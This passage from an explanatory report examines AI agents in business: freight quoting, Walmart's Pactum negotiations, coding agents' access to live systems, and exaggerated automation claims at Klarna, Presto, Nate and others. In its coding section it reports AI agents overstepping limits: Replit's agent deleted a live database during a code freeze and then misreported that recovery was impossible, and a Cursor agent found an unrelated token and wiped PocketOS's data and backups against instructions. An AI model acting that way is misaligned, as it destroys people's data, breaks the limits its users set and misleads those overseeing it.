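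This is hard to reconcile with the slides, in which the account team "sets and maintains" the strategy. Employees may set an outer range, such as a margin between 8% and 20%, and let the agent move within it, which would still be constrained execution. Lee did not mention such a range, and none appears in the slides. Without one, the agent would be choosing commercial policy, which is closer to broad autonomy.

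On its earnings call of 28 October 2026, C.H. Robinson attributed double-digit earnings growth to productivity gains and algorithmic pricing, according to finanzen.at's *C.H. Robinson* (2026). The agents' contribution is harder to isolate. In 2025, the company's revenue minus transport costs fell by 1.9% for full truckloads and rose by 6.6% for shared truckloads, but the state of the freight market affects both figures.

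C.H. Robinson (2026) analysed two years of truckload shipments and found that on-time pickup was 7% better on average when AI handled the orders and appointments. The agents may have received the simpler orders, which would be more likely to run on time anyway. The analysis measured service to customers, so it isn't evidence that the quotes were accurate.

### Walmart's pilot with Pactum

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Hiring buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained, so Walmart tried a chatbot from Pactum. Pactum's co-founder, Martin Rand, wanted to take the human out of at least one side of a negotiation (Fortune, 2021).

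People set the limits before Pactum's chatbot contacts a supplier. Pactum's analysts map a "value function", a formula for how much each concession is worth, according to Chain Store Age. The chatbot then negotiates with the supplier by text, and Walmart's systems record the agreed terms automatically. For a later stage, Walmart staff in charge of budgets helped write the negotiating scenarios, according to Forbes' *Understanding Walmart's Automated Supplier Negotiations*.

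The first pilot covered services and equipment that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts. ProcureCon Supply Chain reports that Walmart invited 100 suppliers, while Packative, a trade blog, gives 89. The later results in the table come from Packative and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, which attributes the savings to Pactum.

| | First pilot | Later use in several countries |
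|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 89 or 100 | About 2,000 |
| Share that reached agreement | 64%, against a target of 20% | 68% |
| Average savings | 1.5% | About 3% |
| Average time to agreement | 11 days | Days rather than weeks |

Accounts of the payment terms also differ. ProcureCon Supply Chain says Walmart gained an average extension of 35 days, while Forbes says Walmart extended the terms to an average of 35 days. If Walmart could borrow at 6% a year, paying 35 days later would be worth about $575 on $100,000 of purchases. Moving from 30 to 35 days would be worth about $82.

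Walmart's pilot is good evidence that small suppliers will make deals with software, but weaker evidence of how much Walmart gained, because a supplier that concedes 1.5% this year can try to recover it in next year's price. The chatbot predated ChatGPT and followed prepared scenarios, so it was closer to an automated decision model than to today's AI agents.

About 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business. Pactum's *Capture savings* puts the figure at 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. Suppliers may hesitate to criticise a system that their largest customer has just introduced. A case study from the Thunderbird School of Global Management also reports difficulty maintaining supplier relationships during the pilots.

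### One negotiation in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A retailer buys $200,000 of cart repairs a year from a small company and pays each invoice after 30 days. The retailer borrows at 6% a year, so each extra day before payment is worth about $33 a year to it (200,000 × 0.06 ÷ 365). If d is the discount and t the number of days before payment, the retailer's yearly gain over the present terms is

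G = 200,000 × d + 32.88 × (t − 30)

A buyer lets the agent accept any offer with a discount between 0% and 3%, payment after 10 to 60 days, and a yearly gain of at least $500.

| Step | Discount | Payment after | Retailer's yearly gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's opening offer | 2% | 60 days | $4,986 | The supplier refuses |
| Supplier's reply | None | 40 days | $329 | Below the minimum gain |
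| Agent's second offer | 1.5% | 10 days | $2,342 | The supplier wants a smaller discount |
| Supplier's second reply | 0.75% | 10 days | $842 | The agent accepts |

Both sides gain because the supplier pays more to borrow than the retailer does. The supplier borrows at 18% a year, so being paid 20 days earlier saves it about $1,973, more than the $1,500 discount it gives. The retailer loses $658 by paying earlier but gets the $1,500.

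Suppose the supplier had asked for payment after 5 days with the same discount. The retailer would still gain $678, but 5 days is outside the permitted range. The agent may repeat its last valid offer, but if the supplier insists, it must stop and pass the case to the buyer. She might agree because the supplier is short of cash and hard to replace, factors the formula doesn't include.

Nobody at the retailer reads the terms of the accepted deal before they take effect. The buyer decided in advance which deals were acceptable, and the agent chose among them.

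### Pactum's customers in 2025 and 2026

Walmart still uses Pactum's software, but recent public information about how widely it does so comes largely from Pactum. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's website for the claim that Walmart has extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Procurement Magazine (2026) says Walmart uses the software "at scale" for payment terms and discounts. Neither claim includes the number of deals a year or the money involved.

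According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics research centre MIT CTL, Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. But at the shipping company Maersk, which has also used Pactum's software, a human expert approves the final agreement.

Pactum says more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending the agents agreed to without human review. It also says the industrial group Honeywell has used the software for over 2,500 autonomous negotiations. Honeywell's payment terms improved by 10%, which would mean six more days to pay suppliers if the terms started at 60 days.

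Pactum has competitors, although some are still early in their work with American retailers. The Israeli company Gain sells a "digital co-worker" called Natalie that negotiates with suppliers, and says it has worked with a large American retailer that it can't name. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents already close deals while companies are still deciding how much authority to give them. In a June interview presenting Pactum's case for automation, Procurement Magazine (2026) accepts that strategic suppliers and major contracts still require human judgment.

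### Why these decisions suit fixed limits

Quotes and small supply contracts suit constrained execution partly because the company itself bears the cost of many mistakes, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim harms the customer. A freight broker loses money if it quotes too low and loses the customer to another broker if it quotes too high.

The sums are also small, and the terms are mostly reversible. C.H. Robinson can change its next quote within minutes, and a retailer can renegotiate a one-year contract. A freight broker knows within days whether the customer accepted and what the truck cost, but a retailer may take months to discover that a supplier has cut corners to afford its discount. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* points out that suppliers also want to compete on more than price. A formula based on discounts and payment days ignores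 their reliability.

A supplier that depends on Walmart is less free to refuse than a customer comparing freight quotes. In the example above, moving payment from 30 to 60 days with no discount would save the retailer $986 a year and cost the supplier $2,959. The retailer would record a saving even though the two companies together would be worse off. The published results include the buyers' gains but not the suppliers' costs.

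Small errors also add up when every deal uses the same formula. If the retailer's true borrowing cost were 10% instead of 6%, the accepted deal would be worth $404 a year, not $842. Across 2,000 such deals, the retailer would overestimate its gains by about $877,000 a year. Checking each agreement against the limits wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every one would comply.

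## Coding agents that change live business systems

The formulas and limits behind freight quotes and supplier deals are software. At some companies, AI agents that read, edit and run code, known as coding agents, now write much of the new software. A company that lets a coding agent change its live systems may be letting it set the rules for thousands of later decisions.

Suppose an online shop delivers free on orders over $50, and one line of code sets that threshold. Each month the shop gets 6,000 orders worth between $35 and $50, and each delivery costs it $6. Lowering the threshold to $35 is a tiny edit, but it would cost the shop $36,000 a month. A code change can also damage records, for example if a program that merges duplicate accounts deletes a customer's order history. It can interrupt service too. When Amazon's customers couldn't check out or see prices in early 2026, the company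 blamed "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026).

### Why developers let agents work alone

Agents probably take more steps without asking anyone in software development than in any other field. Their mistakes usually stay in a copy of the code until someone decides to use it. Automated tests reveal many errors within minutes, and developers can undo an edit because their tools keep earlier versions. An agent that handles complaints has none of these advantages, since its refund or email reaches a customer at once.

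An agent may open files, edit them and run tests hundreds of times for a single task, so approving each step would also use up much of the time it saves. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the company's coding agent, Kiro, requests authorisation before any action by default, but that users can configure which actions it may take. Developers can then review the finished work instead of every step. This may help explain why coding agents were among the most common types in the 2026 survey of British financial firms, which rarely let agents handle customers' money.

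### From a request to the live shop

Suppose the shop's manager wants the lower threshold to apply only to members, who place 1,500 of the 6,000 orders. She asks a coding agent to make the change. The table shows a simplified version of what happens next.

| Stage | What happens | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The agent edits a copy of the shop's code and runs it | Often none for individual steps |
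| Automated tests | Software runs the new code on sample orders | A failed test blocks the change |
| Pull request | The agent proposes adding its changes to the shared code | A person or an AI reviewer reads the changed lines |
| Merge | The changes join the shared code | Rules on whose approval is necessary |
| Deployment | The live shop starts using the new code | Permission to release it, which a person or software may hold |

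If the agent misreads the request and lowers the threshold for everyone, a test with a member's $40 order will still pass. The tests will catch the error only if one of them uses a non-member's order. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have made the same mistake in them. A reviewer who knows what the manager asked for would probably notice, but one who checks only that the code runs properly might not. The mistake would cost the shop an extra $27,000 a month.

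At some companies an employee releases each new version, while at others software automatically releases every merged change that passes its tests. When release is automatic, the last chance for a person to stop a change is the pull request review. If an AI reviewer approves the pull request instead, the change reaches customers before any person has seen it.

An agent with a password for the live database can also bypass this whole sequence. It can change or delete records directly, without a pull request for anyone to review.

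### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

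Both figures are self-reported, and they may not measure the same thing. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers its figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. Pichai did not explain how Google counts, so his 75% could include short completions that an engineer accepted while typing.

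Both companies also sell coding tools and use them unusually heavily. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of about 30% for the share of Microsoft's code written by AI in April 2025. It also cites a study in the journal Science, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that American developers uploaded to the code-hosting site GitHub. These shares have probably risen since.

People may still carefully review code that AI writes. Pichai said engineers approved all of the AI-generated code in his 75% figure, but he didn't say how closely they read it. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge. The company calls human review a new bottleneck but doesn't publish the share of changes that a person reads. In a retrospective analysis, it found that automated review of every change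 would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

Code written by people can also go unreviewed. In the public projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers, about 20% of pull requests without detectable AI use had no formal review by another person. The share of code written by AI therefore doesn't measure the share of decisions made without human review.

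### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so the results are more reliable than a company's own summary of its logs.

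| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not explain all of the increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI use raised output by about 46%. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

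Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests, and the typical one grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

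If the company used to handle 1,000 pull requests a month, about 110 of them had no human review. By April 2026 it would have handled 3,100, and about 990 would have had none. Employees were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold.

Some of those 990 pull requests never merged. If 85% of pull requests merged and only 68% had a human review, at least 17% merged without one, which is a fifth of merged changes. That share would be 38% if every unreviewed pull request merged. These estimates assume that the 85% and 68% describe the same set of pull requests. The study doesn't show how many of the unreviewed changes affected customers, and some would have been to tests or documentation.

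People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the target. They may have approved some of these without properly reviewing them, so 68% is an upper limit on the share that a colleague actually considered.

Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. Human review seems to have declined because the total volume of pull requests grew. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them.

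He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but could not rule out defects and outages that their data missed. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, although the number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level. If reviewers had started letting through many serious bugs, that share would probably have risen. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and the shop could give non-members free delivery for months without anyone complaining. He and colleagues also regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

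### Replit's agent and a code freeze

Reviewing pull requests offers no protection when an agent can act directly on a live system. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software company community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

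The agent had permission to change the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate live and development databases. The code freeze was only an instruction in the chat, so no technical barrier stopped the command.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code.

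### Cursor's agent and the car-rental records

A similar accident on 24 April 2026 did more damage. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers could not operate without the software.

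The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when its login details failed to match. Botcrawl reports that it searched unrelated files and found a token, a digital key to the company's account with the cloud provider Railway. It used the token to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

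PocketOS had given the agent a task in staging, but the token also worked on the live system. Railway's software accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A narrower token, a confirmation step or a backup stored elsewhere would each have prevented the deletion or made it much less serious.

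The disruption lasted about 30 hours, and PocketOS at first had to rebuild what it could by hand. Crane and Railway said the data had been recovered by 30 April (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Most details of the accident come from Crane, who had reason to stress his suppliers' failings more than his own company's handling of the token.

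Crane also published what he called the agent's written confession, but an agent's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. Replit's agent had been wrong even about whether the data could be restored.

### Amazon's disputed Kiro outage

The facts are less certain in the case of the coding agent Kiro. In early 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

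Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the disruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the disruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

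Both explanations can be true. Excessive permissions would explain why Kiro could delete the environment, while the Financial Times described what Kiro did with those permissions. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but Kiro's choice could still have played a part. In these replies, Amazon did not specifically deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

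It is also unclear whether a person approved the deletion. An engineer may have misjudged its effect and authorised it at Kiro's request, or may have configured Kiro to act without approval, as the phrase "without intervention" suggests. Amazon's internal report on the outage could settle the question, but the company has not published it.

Amazon has since required peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, which makes it clearer what check was missing. In its reply, Amazon did not explain how its engineers restored the service. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called that report "entirely false", and it remains unproven because no named source or published document supports it.

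Another dispute followed in March 2026, over outages in Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that none of the incidents discussed involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool did not need permission to change anything itself, because the engineer acted on its advice.

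### Instructions and permissions

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both acted against written instructions. An instruction only makes an action less likely, whereas withholding the permission prevents it. If an agent breaks an instruction in one task out of 10,000 and a company gives its agents 2,000 tasks a week, it can expect a violation about every five weeks. Most would be harmless, but a single violation could delete a database.

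Tighter permissions can also prevent agents from making urgent repairs. If an agent can only read the live database, it can't fix a failure overnight, and the company may lose sales while it waits for an engineer. Companies could reduce these losses by letting agents make changes that are easy to undo and delaying permanent deletions by a day or two. A delay would have helped PocketOS more than having a person watch the agent, because that person would have had only nine seconds to react.

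Amazon's new rule requires a second person to approve an engineer's access to a live system, but it may not require them to approve each change. If a colleague approves access for an afternoon and the engineer lets an agent use it, the agent could make dozens of changes that neither of them has seen.

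## Company claims about automated customer service and order taking

Claims about automated customer service usually reach the public as a single number in a press release, whereas coding tools leave records that outsiders can sometimes study, as He and colleagues did at one software company. Later events make it possible to check customer service claims at four companies. The payments company Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed their staffing plans, the restaurant technology company Presto Automation settled with the SEC, and the founder of the shopping app Nate faces fraud charges.

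### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna is a Swedish company best known for letting shoppers pay later. In February 2024, a month after launching an assistant built on OpenAI's models, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human customer service agents. The announcement included more data than most, but Klarna did not give the context needed to interpret each figure.

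| Published figure | What is unclear |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of customer service chats | How many ended in a decision about money |
| The work of 700 full-time agents | How many chats a human agent handles at once |
| Customer satisfaction on par with human agents | Whether both handled similar problems |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | Whether some customers simply gave up |
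| Less than 2 minutes to resolve a request, down from 11 | Whether the 11 minutes include waiting for an agent |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | How Klarna made this estimate, with ten months of the year left |

The figure of 700 is an estimate of workload, not a count of people who left. Klarna laid off 700 employees in 2022, but TechRadar notes that the two numbers are unconnected.

For 700 people to do the work of Klarna's assistant, each would have to handle about 3,300 conversations a month, or about 20 an hour over 160 working hours. If each conversation took a human agent 11 minutes, she would need to run almost four chats at once. Some chat agents do this, so the figure of 700 is plausible. But if Klarna's staff ran only two chats at once, the assistant would have been doing the work of about 1,300 people, and if the 11 minutes were mostly waiting time, it might have been doing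 the work of fewer than 700.

The satisfaction scores are also hard to compare, because the assistant probably received the easier requests. If human agents handle equal numbers of simple and difficult questions, and score 4.5 out of 5 on the simple ones and 3.9 on the difficult ones, their average is 4.2. An assistant that handles only simple questions and scores 4.2 would be "on par" with them, even though they score 4.5 on the same questions.

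### Answering a question and deciding a refund

A conversation with Klarna's assistant may or may not involve a decision. If a customer asks when her next payment is due, the assistant only looks up the date. If she has returned a pair of shoes, the assistant might pause her payments until the shop confirms they arrived, which is a small decision that a fixed rule could cover. If she says the box arrived empty and the shop says it was full, someone has to weigh the evidence and decide who loses the money.

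In a customer story about Klarna, OpenAI says Klarna's assistant can handle tasks including "managing refunds and returns". That could mean telling a customer where a refund is, starting one that the shop has already agreed to, or deciding whether to approve one. Only the last gives the assistant authority over the outcome. OpenAI sells the technology, so the story is weak evidence of how much authority Klarna has given the assistant.

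The 2.3 million conversations in Klarna's announcement include all these types, so the total doesn't show how many refunds the assistant approved alone. It could have approved 115,000 in a month, if 5% of the conversations involved such a refund, or none, if it passed every refund request to employees.

### Klarna's return to hiring people

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring customer service staff again so that customers could always speak to a person. He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered.

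This admission is hard to reconcile with the 2024 claim of equal satisfaction, but it doesn't contradict the claim about volume. Klarna kept the assistant, which could still have been answering most of the chats while customers with difficult problems got worse service. The average satisfaction score might barely change if simple requests far outnumber difficult ones.

In November 2025, two months after listing its shares in New York, Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company $60 million. By Klarna's account, it had expanded the assistant's work while hiring people. The hiring is therefore not proof that the technology had failed, although many reports presented it that way. The 853 figure is again the company's estimate, and it doesn't show how many refunds or disputes the assistant settled.

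### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, used a similar claim to justify cutting jobs. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot. The bot triages incoming calls, according to Crozier's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (2025), so it mainly decides where a call goes. However, the bank also spoke of "automating simple queries", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

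The bank said that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if this was correct, it would explain only a small part of the 45 redundancies. If each call and the paperwork after it took ten minutes, 2,000 calls would fill about 333 hours, or about nine full-time jobs at 38 hours a week. To fill all 45 jobs, each call would have to take about 51 minutes. The bank may have expected further reductions or had other reasons for the cuts.

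According to ITPro, the Finance Sector Union disputed that calls were falling, based on information from its members, and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. On 21 August the bank reversed the decision, apologised, and let the employees choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy. The Cootamundra Herald puts total job cuts at 90, including the 45.

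The bank's public statement admitted less than many headlines suggested. It said that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. This passage doesn't mention call volumes. The Australian Financial Review reported a more specific admission. In its account, relayed by The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the bank conceded that calls had risen, and managers had resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which relays the same newspaper, says instead that the bank conceded that workloads had increased.

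Employees could have more work without taking more calls if the bot answers the quick questions and leaves them the longer ones. Calls could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot. Suppose customers used to make 50,000 calls a week and now make 54,000, of which the bot handles 2,000. Employees would then answer 52,000 calls, 2,000 more than before, even though the bot had saved them 2,000. The bank would have underestimated how many employees it needed, even if it was right about the bot.

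### Presto's orders, typed in from abroad

The evidence against Presto Automation is much stronger because it comes from a regulator that examined internal messages. Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that takes drive-through orders at fast-food restaurants. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company stated in five filings that the system eliminated "human order taking". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), people were entering the vast majority of the orders placed through Presto's own technology.

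Presto's software could not process a driver's order without a human worker. The software turned the driver's speech into text, and a worker abroad, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order into the restaurant's system. The software then read a confirmation to the driver.

| Version of Presto Voice | In use from | Orders that needed an off-site worker |
|---|---|---|
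| Built on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto | November 2021 or earlier | Some, but the share is not public |
| Presto's own, original version | September 2022 | 100% |
| Presto's own, advanced version, at a few restaurants | June 2023 | About 70% |

Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If workers abroad had entered 100 drive-through orders and restaurant staff had needed to step in for four of them, Presto would have reported a rate of 96%, even though all 100 orders involved human help.

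Even the restaurant-staff figure was too high for Presto's own technology. In December 2023 the company disclosed that restaurants using it had an average non-intervention rate of 85%, and only some reached 95%. The rates of 95% to 99% that Presto had reported earlier for "automated order completion" came from restaurants using Hi Auto's technology. Hi Auto supplied the data, and Presto had not checked it independently.

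Presto executives knew that the wording could mislead. In October 2022, one warned colleagues against quoting an automation rate to customers because it implied that nobody supervised the system. In January 2023, another objected that the company was advertising high accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". In their messages, executives called the workers "humans in the loop", although the workers did the job themselves.

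Presto corrected its claims in stages after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In August 2023 it was still claiming that the system took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*. In November it disclosed that more than 70% of orders needed a human agent, which became the figure cited in the press. In December it explained that the 70% figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version. At most of the other restaurants, people still entered every order.

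Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of company directors. The SEC said it had taken Presto's financial condition into account. One of the violations requires only negligence, so the order doesn't establish that Presto set out to deceive investors.

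The 70% may overstate how much help the advanced version needed. Presto's later chief executive argued that off-site workers stepped in too often and kept the software from learning from unusual orders, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. Verdict Foodservice reports that Presto then introduced a version without off-site workers, which passes orders it can't complete to restaurant staff. For that version, a non-intervention rate that counts only restaurant staff would measure what investors originally thought it measured.

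### The charges over Nate's shopping app

Nate said its app would complete online checkouts for shoppers. When a user tapped "buy" on a pair of sneakers, for example, Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase on the shop's website. If it had worked as described, it would have been an early AI agent that spent its users' money without any employee involved.

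In April 2025, American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He had told investors that Nate could make online purchases "without human intervention", except in "edge cases" where the AI failed. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. When a tropical storm hit the country in October 2021, Nate set up a second centre in Romania, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*.

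Prosecutors say that Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that showed it. He also allegedly had investors' orders handled first so that the app would seem to work smoothly, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A successful test purchase shows that the service works, but not whether software or a person completed the order.

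The success rate of 93% to 97% that Saniger allegedly quoted measures how often a purchase went through, which a call centre could achieve without any AI. The SEC, which brought a parallel civil case, alleges in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* that the actual rate was lower than he claimed. Prosecutors say he raised more than $40 million.

An earlier press report gives a somewhat different automation rate. In 2022, sources told a publication that people had handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions during 2021, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*, which would mean software completed up to 40% at times. The accounts may differ because Nate's engineers allegedly built simple bots in autumn 2021, which automated some purchases but were not the AI Saniger had described. The sources may also have been counting purchases in which software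 did only part of the work.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September 2026, and a status conference was scheduled for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement. The charges remain allegations, so Nate is weaker evidence than Presto.

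### AI washing and the cases of 2026

AI washing is named after greenwashing, which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. Presto exaggerated what its AI could do and hid the human workers behind it, and Nate's founder is accused of the same. Commonwealth Bank's claim may have been a planning mistake. Renaming old software is a milder form of AI washing, as when a trade publication called the payment models agents.

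American regulators pursue AI washing under existing laws against deception. The SEC brought its first cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, brought more than a dozen related cases in 2025, many of them over claims made to other businesses, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*.

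The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). The case closest to AI agents concerns TSAI Pro, which allegedly promised guaranteed profits to people who rented AI trading bots that the SEC says did not exist. Cryptoaiml allegedly advertised AI trading signals with 98% accuracy but made no trades. GenesisAI, a marketplace for AI models, settled over claims that included a customer waiting list the SEC says did not exist.

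None of these three cases involves a working agent whose owner exaggerated its independence. Such a case would be harder to prove, because both sides could agree that the agent exists and argue only over what words such as "autonomous" mean. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that his agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). The law firm expects the next cases to focus more on how companies finance AI than on whether they use it.

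Private investors have been more active. Cornerstone Research counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). Many of these concern sales forecasts or spending on data centres, so the total doesn't measure how often companies exaggerate automation. But Torys' *AI Washing Litigation* (2026) lists allegations that a company rebranded itself as an AI company while using low-cost remote workers instead of AI.

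### Why companies exaggerate or play down automation

Investors value a company more highly if they expect it to grow without hiring, because software can serve twice as many customers at little extra cost, while a call centre needs almost twice as many people. Presto was moving from restaurant tablets to AI when it went public in 2022, in a deal that included about $55.5 million from investors. Klarna made its claim while it was reportedly considering a stock market listing, after a year that had begun with steep losses (Fortune, 2024).

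One company's claim also puts pressure on others. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* says that every company the firm spoke to afterwards wanted to know how to get similar customer support. Sequoia had invested in Klarna. A manager whose board has read about 700 agents has a reason to announce a large number too, even if her figures are only a few weeks old.

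Companies have the opposite incentive when they answer regulators. They benefit from emphasising their human reviewers, because some privacy and health insurance laws are easier to satisfy if a person took part in the decision.

Suppose an agent pays 10,000 refunds a month, and two employees read 300 of them afterwards. The company can truthfully tell investors that the agent handles refunds autonomously and tell its regulator that staff oversee the agent, but each statement leaves out what the other audience would want to know. It is therefore worth comparing what a company tells different audiences. Statements that agree are more credible, because the company had reasons to slant them in opposite directions.

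Companies may also play down their use of AI to investors. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York let part of a lawsuit proceed in which investors accuse the health company CVS of concealing from them that its profits depended largely on AI, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. The ruling doesn't establish that CVS did so.

### How to check a claim about automation

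The four cases suggest five things to check in such a claim: the unit it counts, the exceptions it leaves out, who handles the failures, the date of the figures and whether any independent record supports them. In a hypothetical example, a retailer announces that its AI agent "handles 80% of customer requests without human intervention", based on a month in which 10,000 customers contacted it.

| Check | What the reader learns | Requests remaining |
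|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | The retailer left out 3,000 customers who asked for a person at once, so 80% means 5,600 of 7,000 | 5,600 |
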